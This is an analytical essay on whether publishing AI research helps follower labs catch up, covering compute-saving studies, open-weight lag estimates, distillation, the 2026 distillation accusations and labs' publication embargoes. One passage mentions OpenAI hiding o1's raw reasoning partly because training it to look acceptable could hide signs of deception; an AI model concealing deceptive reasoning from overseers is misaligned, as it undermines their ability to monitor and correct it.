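The fixed saving leaves the ratio at ten, but the follower can now build a model that used to take 20 units of compute. If its effective compute was already growing tenfold a year, it can build that model 3.6 months sooner. The growing saving helps the follower just as much, but the leader pulls further ahead.

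If the leader already uses the method, publication halves the ratio in either case, from 20 to 10 or from 50 to 25. Even a saving that grows with scale therefore favours the leader only if the leader lacked the method before publication.

Two MIT studies, both co-authored by Neil Thompson, help show which kind of saving is more common. One compares existing models and the other reports new experiments.

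### Comparing 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected it for guessing, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

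The log-odds are ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, which would raise that score to 69%. The period term measures how much models from all developers improved over time at the same compute. The developer term measures how much better one company's models are than those of small developers at the same compute in the same period. The remainder is specific to each model.

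At the same compute, models from the last nine months of the sample scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first year. A tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of 0.79, so shared progress was worth about a 7.5-fold increase in compute (10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79)). Models from the middle period, which began in October 2023, already had all of the gain from shared progress.

Published methods account for only part of the 7.5. The period term also includes better public text, methods that several companies found separately, and training on the answers of stronger models. Some of it may come from better downloadable weights, since 770 of the models on the sample's main leaderboard derive from 211 base models. A published method that only a few companies adopted would mostly show up in the developer term or the remainder.

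Shared progress made a modest difference at the frontier. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to extra compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to OpenAI's advantage over Meta. These add up to more than 2.5 because GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower than predicted. By their accounting, compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

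Shared progress mattered much more to developers of small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress again contributed 0.7, and the developers' own techniques 0.8. Shared progress therefore accounted for about half of Nvidia's savings in compute, while for OpenAI it was a small addition to a huge increase in compute.

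### What counts as a developer's own technique

Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Their coefficients imply that OpenAI was about ten times as efficient and Anthropic about nine times, but these two estimates are so uncertain that either company may have had no advantage.

A developer's techniques can include good datasets and stronger "teacher" models. Microsoft's small Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as an example of what synthetic data can do, were trained largely on text generated by other models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The compute figure for Minitron leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A competitor that knew every detail of Nvidia's method would still need a strong model to start from.

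The compute figures for the large closed models, including GPT-4.5, are also uncertain because they are one outsider's estimates. If the GPT-4.5 figure were ten times too high, extra compute would have contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the rise. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates, leaving DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, and again found that compute mattered most.

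But the study's compute figure for V3 appears to be about 18 times too high. It matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. With the lower number, extra compute explains about 0.5 of V3's 1.8 log-odds advantage over Llama 2 70B, not 1.5. Better methods and data would then explain most of the improvement in V3, the strongest Chinese model in that comparison. The same mistake would make the study's estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency, 2.3 times that of small developers, too low.

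Mertens and colleagues also left ten reasoning models, including o1, out of the sample because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they added the models, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier but explained less of the progress. The sample's last leader, GPT-4.5, was a very large model without o1-style reasoning training. In 2026, Epoch AI observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

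### Small fixed savings and two that grew

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests how much compute individual techniques save. The researchers took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern feature at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a better way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and the optimizer AdamW by 1.67 compared with a simpler one. Moving a normalisation step saved the most, a factor of 1.87.

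The savings also overlapped. Four changes that together should have saved a factor of 3.55 saved only a factor of 1.33. The university researcher's factor of 1.5 would be a good result by these standards, but a developer that already uses many other improvements might save less than she measured. If leaders use more of these improvements than followers do, they would lose more of the benefit.

The move from LSTMs to Transformers was different because its value grew with scale. The researchers trained a range of LSTMs and Transformers with up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In their fitted curves, ten times the compute removes 14% of an LSTM's avoidable loss and 19% of a Transformer's.

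If two developers with a tenfold difference in compute both made this switch from LSTMs, the one with more compute would gain more. To get the same advantage with LSTMs, it would have needed about 24 times its rival's compute. The switch would not make the rival take longer to catch up, though, because it would still match the leader's current model once its own compute had grown tenfold.

DeepMind's Chinchilla finding, that developers should train smaller models on more text, also became more valuable with scale. By the paper's formula, switching from OpenAI's earlier rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 for a training run of 10²⁰ calculations, and by a factor of about seven for one of 10²³, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A university group training at the smaller scale would have gained little, while a company training at the larger scale could save most of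 its compute. These estimates assume that developers had been following OpenAI's rule exactly, and nobody knows how many were.

At the scale of notable models in 2023, the researchers estimate a 352-fold gain from moving to early Transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla rebalancing. Together these make up 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. All the fixed savings they included combine to give only a 2.6-fold gain. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

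The size of these gains is very uncertain. The 2023 estimate is for a run about 65,000 times larger than the largest Transformer runs tested, which used about 2 × 10¹⁷ calculations. The researchers found that changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% could move the total gain from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version for extrapolating so far. The increase from 7.9 to 29 is more reliable because it comes from the range the researchers tested, though better-tuned LSTMs might have reduced it.

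Mertens and colleagues tested whether extra compute became more valuable over the period they studied. The effect of a tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 to 0.80 in log-odds, but the rise could easily be due to chance. Their sample starts after Transformers and the Chinchilla result had spread, so it would miss both of those large changes.

Other techniques may also save more compute at scale. *On the Origin* treats mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a fixed twofold saving. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving keeps growing with scale. One estimates a sevenfold saving for a run of 10²² calculations and the other a twentyfold saving for a run of 10²⁰, so the size of the saving is still very uncertain.

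Forethought also argues that such methods become easier to discover as compute grows, because at large scale even a clumsy version beats the old method by a wide margin. If so, a leader is more likely to find one without help, while a small laboratory may test the same idea and see no benefit. Publication would then save the small laboratory more time than it saves the leader, but the method would be less useful at the laboratory's scale.

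### Better data may help small models most

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much public datasets contributed by training models with every combination of seven public model recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For runs of 10¹⁹ calculations, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, while the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gains would give a factor of 44, but they overlapped, and the paper's yearly rate for both together implies a factor of about 15 over six years.

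At this scale, then, a small developer could get most of the benefit by downloading a dataset. Patel and Han suspect that better filtering matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, but a large one can absorb it and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. If that is right, a paper on filtering helps developers with less compute more, even when it is equally new to everyone.

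Patel and Han think work on model design was valuable mainly because it made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory. They could not measure this benefit in their small runs, and it goes mostly to developers that can afford large ones.

### Reinforcement learning

Neither MIT study says much about reinforcement learning, which now accounts for many of the gains in reasoning. The best public comparison is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours testing published methods, mostly on maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. For each method they fitted a curve:

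score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. A new method can lower M, which saves compute, or raise the ceiling, which allows a higher final score.

These improvements help different developers. Suppose the starting score is 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 2. The follower spends M on training and the leader spends ten times as much.

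| | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 40% | 59.6% |
| New method that halves M | 52% | 59.9% |
| New method that raises the ceiling to 70% | 45% | 69.5% |

Halving M gives the follower 12 points and the leader almost nothing, because the leader is already close to the ceiling. Raising the ceiling gives the leader about 10 points and the follower 5. In practice, a leader that had reached the ceiling would move to harder problems or a larger model, where a method that needs less compute would help it again.

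Khatri and colleagues found that most details, such as how to average the loss across answers, mainly changed how much compute training needed. But calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision, a fix the Chinese developer MiniMax had identified, raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. MiniMax's CISPO and Alibaba's GSPO, two formulas for updating the model, also raised the ceiling. A leader that lacked these methods could have gained more from them than another follower would.

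A lab whose own recipe was good might not have gained much from the published methods. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then removed them one at a time, the performance ceiling hardly moved. In the combined recipe, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it did help a larger model.

Small tests can also point to the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues found that training on fewer problems at a time gave better results at first but levelled off at lower performance. They could predict the result of a long run from its first half, and they released their code for fitting the curves behind these predictions. A follower that reads their results can avoid some expensive mistakes, but it still needs a lot of compute to test a new method. Their largest run took 100,000 chip-hours, which fast followers can afford but most universities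 can't. DeepSeek used about as many for R1-Zero, though on older chips.

Developers with more compute may also need different settings. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the training budget. With more attempts, the model is more likely to solve a hard problem at least once and so have a success to learn from. But the benefit levels off. In one set of runs, 512 attempts per problem did as well as any larger number up to 2,048. A leader would need a better model or new problems to make use of still more compute.

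Larger models learn faster from reinforcement learning, but this advantage may level off. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems. Each unit of compute improved the larger models more, but the further gains beyond 32 billion parameters were small. Followers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot already train models well above that size. Tan and colleagues also found that a developer could reuse each problem up to 25 times with no significant loss of performance, which helps anyone with few good problems.

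How much a developer gains from a published method also depends on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with up to a billion parameters. Models pretrained on more games improved faster with the same reinforcement learning. They found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward.

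A published reinforcement learning method should therefore be worth more to a developer with a well-trained base model. Open-weight models reduce the advantage this gives leaders, because a small company can download a strong one and apply the method to it. The company still has to pay for the reinforcement learning, but that can cost far less than pretraining. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, under 4% of what it had used to pretrain the base model.

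## How far followers trail and how they catch up

By the earlier calculation, a follower with the leaders' methods and a tenth of their compute should trail by about 8 to 12 months. The best open-weight models trail by less than that on most overall tests. Either they have help that the calculation leaves out, or the tests overstate their ability.

### Measuring the lag

Raschka measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. A model's lag at release is the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights came out. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because another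 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323, was 175 days behind at release and 177 days behind two days later. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

A lag therefore depends partly on how recently the follower released something. Raschka's lags at release are easier to compare. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Even these use the date the weights appeared, which can be later than the date the model became available. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro 12 days before it released the weights, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the company was at most 52 days behind. On a different Artificial Analysis index, the score Willison gives for K3.1 Pro is above Fable 5.1's and below only Claude Opus 5.5's.

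Using its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which also combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The lag for any one model is much less certain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. OpenAI's models went from 150 to 158 between August 2025 and that April, so Kimi K2.6 could be anywhere from level with the frontier to more than eight months behind. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors that affect all models alike would cancel out in a comparison.

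The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch based this estimate on its cybersecurity index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

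In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, comparing models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed.

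### Why the real gap may be larger

When a test's questions are public, developers can tune a model to them, deliberately or not, because the questions can end up in the training data and developers can train models on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Tuning could explain the difference, although the two groups of benchmarks may also measure different skills.

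Results on realistic work are similar. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and short research articles. The closed models did best on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, but Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with those. AISI, however, says it probably underestimated the open-weight models it tested slightly, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

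Public comparisons also leave out the leaders' unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. Buck Shlegeris notes that Anthropic had used it internally for a month before publishing its test results. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in an Anthropic article, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Measured from Anthropic's first internal use, the lag was about six months. Followers also test their models before release, so the right correction is the difference between the two companies' delays, but outsiders rarely know either delay.

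### Less compute, but plenty of experiments

The compute gap is easier to see than the gap in methods. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, so the 10% figure may understate the compute they can use.

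Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out five and a half months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored nearly as high, with 148 against 150. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations and that of GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. If it is roughly right, Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute.

Epoch AI finds that two followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would need few experiments if they could simply copy finished methods, so copying hasn't replaced research at these companies. Some of the experiments may be part of copying, though, since a company has to find out which settings make someone else's method work on its own system, as the *DAPO* team did with DeepSeek's.

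### Routes to a follower

Knowledge can reach a follower in at least six ways:

- Papers and code. GRPO and Muon spread among Chinese developers in this way, and both came from outside the leading companies.
- Open weights. A company can build on another developer's model, as the makers of Composer 2 did with Kimi K2.5.
- Staff who change jobs. Researchers have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, for example. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, which limits how much Chinese companies gain from this.
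- Talk, including the gossip that reaches Shlegeris. He thinks that few facts are known across all the leading companies but not to the public.
- Products that reveal what is possible, as o1 did for reasoning.
- Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

Nobody has measured what share of followers' progress comes from each route. Outsiders can count papers and derived models, but not conversations. Economists have estimated the combined effect of such spillovers in other industries. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor guide to a model's abilities, but Epoch AI doubts that spillovers of this size could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Most of these routes also help leaders. Distillation is the main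 exception, because a leader has little to learn from a weaker model's answers.

### How distillation works

In the original method, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and all other tokens 4% between them. Training adjusts the student to reduce

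loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln student's probability)

where Σ means adding up over all possible tokens. The student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Toronto.

A competitor usually sees only the text that the teacher writes. It can collect a large number of answers, discard the bad ones and train its own model to predict the rest, one token at a time:

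loss = −ln (student's probability for the token the teacher wrote)

A competitor can use supervised fine-tuning to train its model on text generated by another model, called the teacher. Each token in that text carries less information than the teacher's full set of probabilities over possible tokens, but the competitor doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. AI companies use "distillation" for both training on the text and training on the probabilities.

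DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family using about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI estimates that these contain around 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions that developers use for pretraining. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on AIME, MATH (a broader set of maths problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
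|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model kept most of R1's performance on MATH but scored about 51 points lower than R1 on AIME. Its GPQA score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. R1 is also much larger than the table suggests, because it uses only a small part of its network for each token.

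How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less for MATH. Its evidence on broad ability is weaker. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini, a smaller model that OpenAI probably distilled from it, preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

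Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Small models can't hold all the knowledge in a large one, and distilled models may do well mainly on the tests their makers had in mind. A follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself. Leaders can also keep their best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

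Distillation could account for much of the unexplained closeness between followers and leaders. If it were worth a fivefold increase in compute, a tenfold gap would shrink to twofold, or a lag of about two and a half to three and a half months when effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year. If it were worth a threefold increase, the lag would be about four to six months.

### The accusations of 2026

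In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

The token counts below assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure that Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

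| Company | Exchanges, at least | Tokens | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding agents and tool use |

Some of the alleged methods went beyond copying answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and used it as a reward model by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

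Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and account data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. That is fairly specific evidence that the exchanges took place, though outsiders can't check it. There is much less support for Anthropic's claim that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on such extraction. Lambert thought 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and only MiniMax's total is that large. DeepSeek's total is smaller than the dataset it used to train the small Qwen models. Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for the chip export controls it already favoured.

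In July the White House made a similar claim about Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Moonshot couldn't have learned a new network design, for example, from Claude's answers.

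Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied with a joke in a post that the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. But Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was publicly available by 9 June, which would have given Moonshot about five weeks. Neither period is long enough to pretrain a model of K3's size and then improve it, but a company can add another model's answers to its training data in the last weeks of post-training. The dates therefore make it unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, though they don't rule out that Moonshot used it.

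### Did published research shorten the lag?

A short lag doesn't show that publication caused it. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, yet DeepSeek released R1 only 130 days after a closed model had reached the same score, having found some of the core ideas independently. The leaders were already holding back papers by 2024, but changes in the lag since then don't show how much their secrecy mattered, because followers could still learn from one another's papers. Across general benchmarks, open models were closest to the frontier around R1's release in January 2025, according to *How far behind are open models?*, and Epoch AI's latest estimate of the average lag is a month longer than its earlier one. In cybersecurity, however, AISI found that open-weight models were closer to the frontier in mid-2026 than they had been for most of 2025.

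The same lag also fits many explanations. A fivefold gain that shrinks a tenfold gap to twofold could come entirely from distillation. It could equally come from a 2.5-fold gain through distillation and a twofold gain from published methods the leaders already had, or from the follower's own research.

A steady lag doesn't show that papers had no effect. If a paper speeds up leaders and followers by a month each, both build more capable models sooner and the lag between them stays the same. To measure a paper's effect on a follower, someone would have to train the follower's model with and without the published method, keeping the distilled data and everything else unchanged. Moonshot or DeepSeek could do this on a small scale for a method like Muon.

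## Delaying, redacting and selecting what labs publish

The leading companies act as if publication helps their rivals. They release some papers months late, cut details from others and keep some results to themselves. Followers eventually get a delayed paper, but they may never get the details a company leaves out.

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind, reported that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company reportedly blocked some papers altogether.

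The scientists said the rules protected Google's competitive position, and one couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. OpenAI built its GPT models on the architecture described in that paper, so Google knows how much a publication can help a rival.

DeepMind did not deny the embargo in its response. The company said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, spoke more directly in January 2026, telling Albergotti that commercial pressure stopped companies from sharing some work as openly as before. He called this a shame but understandable (*Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti, 2026).

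### What OpenAI left out of GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's test results at length but omits its size, design, training data, training method and compute. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected that to change. OpenAI also planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on whether to publish more.

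This redaction had no end date, but it may have kept the details secret for only four months. The newsletter SemiAnalysis then published what it said were GPT-4's design and training costs. OpenAI never confirmed them, so competitors had to decide how far to trust them.

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model. Training the reasoning to look acceptable could hide signs of deception, so OpenAI wanted to avoid such training, but it also did not want customers to read unfiltered text. That is a good reason to hide the reasoning from ordinary users, but it doesn't explain why safety researchers outside the company couldn't see it.

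The simpler, competitive reason for withholding raw reasoning is that it is excellent material for distillation. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said in January 2025 that showing all of it would lead to "competitive distillation". By then DeepSeek had released R1, which displayed its reasoning in full. Followers that wanted examples of long reasoning had waited about four months for a substitute. OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries in February.

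### What Anthropic and Meta choose to release

Anthropic chooses what to publish by subject. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said it generally didn't publish research aimed at making AI better at all kinds of tasks, because it didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. When it explained the same practice to Albergotti a year later, it cited competition instead.

The practice seems to have continued. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. "Generally" has always allowed exceptions. In 2024, for example, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, which makes any developer's models more useful.

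Anthropic has mostly dropped a related restraint on releasing models. *Core Views* also says that Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back from the public until competitors' models had nearly caught up. In November 2026 Anthropic released the model that ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index. It still restricts some models, as it did with Mythos Preview, but it no longer waits for others to reach the frontier first. Competitors can learn from its products, so its rule on papers does less to slow the field than it did in 2023.

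In early 2024, Albergotti described Meta as the one large company that still made its research public. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He also told investors that he wondered whether sharing very large models mainly helped competitors. By April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow "eventually", so the length of the delay was unknown.

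### How much time a delay buys

An embargo only holds up readers who wouldn't have found the result before it ended. For a reader that lacks the technique, an embargo of E months adds one term to the earlier formula:

months gained from the paper = max(0, d − E − r)

As before, d is the wait without the paper and r is the time needed to put it to use. The table sets r to zero and E to six to keep the arithmetic simple.

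| Months the reader would need alone | Gain if the paper appears at once | Gain after the embargo | Months the embargo takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 24 | 24 | 18 | 6 |

If a paper is delayed by six months, a follower that would have found the technique in four gains nothing from it, whereas immediate publication would have saved it those four months. A follower that needs nine months gets the technique three months early instead of nine. A university group that would have needed two years still gets it 18 months early, which is three-quarters of the time immediate publication would have saved. A company that wants to stay ahead of close rivals can therefore get most of what it wants from a short embargo, which harms academics much less than permanent secrecy would.

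An embargo removes a larger share of a follower's gain when the follower also needs time to implement the paper. In the earlier invented example, the follower had a 90% chance of lacking the technique, would have found it on its own in nine months, and needed two months to implement it from the paper. A six-month embargo cuts its expected gain from 6.3 months to 0.9 months.

In May 2024, DeepMind published its paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins together with other molecules, without the code. It released the code six months later for non-commercial use, after scientists objected. By September, the start-up Chai Discovery had already released a comparable model. The missing code had therefore delayed Chai by four months at most, and DeepMind released it too late to help Chai build that model.

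A company can turn the temporary advantage from delaying one paper into a standing one by delaying every important paper. Suppose it finds four techniques a year, each of which cuts the compute it needs by a factor of 1.2, and holds each back for six months. On average, two are under embargo at any time. If their savings don't overlap, they multiply the company's effective compute by 1.44, which is equivalent to 1.3 to 1.9 months of progress when effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year. If a follower would find each technique itself in four months, the advantage shrinks to 0.9 to 1.3 months. Both ranges are substantial compared with the best open-weight model's three-month lag.

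### Leaks, departures and finished products

Those figures assume that the company keeps its secrets until the embargo ends. Suppose instead that a technique has a 10% chance each month of reaching a rival that would need more than a year to discover it on its own. A six-month embargo keeps the technique from that rival for 4.7 months on average. If the chance is 25% a month, the average falls to 3.3 months, and extending the embargo to a year adds less than three weeks to it.

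Departing staff can take secrets with them. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks the movements of technical staff. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A new employee can also explain what a paper leaves out, which may make *r* shorter for a hire than for a publication. Companies can slow this down with non-compete clauses. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind held some of its British staff to clauses lasting up to a year, longer than the embargo.

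The people who leave mostly take their knowledge to other American companies, two of which are frontier leaders. An embargo probably works better against Chinese followers, because they hire few people from the leading American companies.

That may also explain a disagreement about whether secrecy slows AI down. Staff at the top companies tend to tell Albergotti that it doesn't, because people change jobs so fast that the companies might as well publish. Hassabis thinks the retreat from open research has slowed the field. The staff can learn what other leaders are doing from friends and new colleagues, while a university group or a distant follower usually has to wait for the paper.

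Releasing a product can also end an embargo early. If Google finishes a paper in January and in March starts selling a model that uses the method, competitors can study the model four months before they can read the paper. Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026) describes a campaign in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to work out how it reasons. Google says it detected the campaign, blocked the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Prompting a model would not reveal a cheaper way to pretrain one, so an embargo on that kind of paper should stay effective for longer.

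### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies have recently begun to show outside evaluators information that they won't publish, so they also have to decide what the evaluators may disclose. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI soon said much the same. But two people told Reuters that both companies sought strict control over such reports until at least 5 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

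The companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two companies at once. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports from new firms until those firms understood its models. OpenAI said it usually removed secret details but did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

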